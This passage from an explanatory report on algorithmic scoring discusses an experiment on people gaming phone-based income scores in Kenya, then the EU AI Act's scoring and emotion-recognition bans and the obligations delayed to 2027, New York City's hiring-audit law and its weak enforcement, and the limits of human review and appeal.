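The researchers then built two scores for guessing a person's income. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the ordinary score added 0.63 cents to a person's payment for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The second score also considered how hard it was for people to change each behavior to game the score. It added 0.54 cents per outgoing call, deducted only 0.11 cents per outgoing text, and used evening texts instead of incoming ones.

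In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were high earners. Some saw only that offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behavior. Other challenges rewarded people for resembling someone intelligent or someone who used their phone a lot. The table shows the typical error in the payments, with extra weight on large errors.

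| Score | Income, hidden | Income, disclosed | All three traits, hidden | All three traits, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.24 | $3.87 | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Built for gaming | $3.23 | $3.66 | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Across the three traits, disclosing the ordinary score raised its error by 23%. When disclosed, the score that allowed for gaming had an error only 8% higher than the hidden ordinary score, and Björkegren and colleagues treat that 8% as an upper limit on how much error transparency adds. But the score that allowed for gaming was also more accurate when hidden. For an organization already using it, disclosure would raise the error by 13%, from $3.80 to $4.31.

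In the experiment, people who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The main comparison also has limits. The three behaviors in the ordinary score explained less than 2% of the differences in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Each version's income results come from only 74 to 91 weekly observations. A useful credit score, with more money at stake and years for tricks to spread, could perform better or worse.

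The method may be cheaper to use elsewhere, because a lender might get a rough idea of which data are easy to manipulate without running a long experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behavior. Their predictions implied that the behaviors were easier to change than the experiment found, but the predicted and experimental estimates of difficulty had a correlation of 0.75.

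### Limits on scoring in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some scores whether or not the scoring rule is public. Its social scoring ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

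The ban applies to companies as well as governments. A landlord who used AI to reject tenants over their political posts would probably break it, but a bank that scores borrowers on how they repaid earlier loans normally would not. The Act doesn't cover a points scheme whose rules officials wrote entirely by hand, because that isn't an AI system.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. European Commission guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace and limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer in the EU therefore can't use software to judge whether an applicant sounds nervous, but this ban doesn't stop the employer from analyzing the sentiment of written answers. Software that converts facial expressions into an "affinity" score is harder to classify, because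 the vendor could argue that affinity is a personality trait rather than an emotion.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the amended timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps that date. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Bans on scoring are the most direct remedy when people keep quiet for fear of being scored on what they say. Ana would have less reason to delete her post about the strike if she knew that no employer could lawfully score her on it. But a ban can reassure only people who know about it, and researchers studying chilling effects have not tested whether bans on scoring make people speak more freely.

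The Act allows most scoring in hiring and management, under certain conditions. AI that filters applications, evaluates workers or helps decide promotions and dismissals counts as high-risk, as does most AI that rates creditworthiness. Developers must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, inform workers before using it on them, and tell applicants when it helps make decisions about them. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, including the AI's role in it. These duties could reduce guesswork about how people are scored, though employers don't have to publish the formula.

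Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier moved the date for employment and credit assessment to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Until the new date, the Act does not require an employer to tell an applicant that AI ranked her CV.

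### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required such notices since July 2023, when its Local Law 144 took effect. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must tell candidates that they use such software and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. They must also commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary.

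The notice addresses applicants' guesswork about what the AI assesses. In the experiments by Lakhiwal and colleagues, a fuller explanation of this removed most of the extra invention in applicants' answers. The bias audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the auditor reports that the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

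The audit can also miss differences in who gets interviewed. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could pass over nearly all the women even if men and women score above the median at similar rates.

Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone,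 gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other factors can therefore avoid both the audit and the notice.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency that enforces the law had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

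### Human review and appeal

Local Law 144 also requires notices to explain how candidates can request another selection process. DLA Piper calls this a right to opt out, but the city's rules don't oblige employers to offer an alternative. A candidate who asks for one reveals that she is uncomfortable with the software, which could seem risky.

European data protection law gives people a stronger right to human review when a decision that seriously affects them is fully automated. In 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't remove the protection by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

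Human review is only useful if the reviewer judges the case independently. In the experiment by Lakhiwal and colleagues, evaluators deferred to an AI score when they saw one, so reviewers might do better if they assessed the application before seeing the score. Review can also reduce guesswork a little, since the promise of a final human decision removed about half of the AI assessment effect.

For an average job in the pymetrics data, reviewing each rejected application for five minutes would take roughly 84 hours. If only 5% of rejected applicants appealed, reviewing their applications would take about four hours, but they might not be the people the software had treated worst. To appeal, an applicant has to know about the score, suspect a mistake and have the confidence to complain.

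Appeals also correct only the errors that hurt the person being scored. A qualified applicant may challenge a rejection, but someone who got an interview by gaming the software has no reason to appeal. Appeals help even less when people censor themselves, because Ana can't ask a reviewer to reconsider a post she has deleted. They may be most useful in workplaces that score people repeatedly, such as the British call centers, where agents disliked the software less if they could easily challenge a score. The managers who judge such appeals would first need to understand the scoring.
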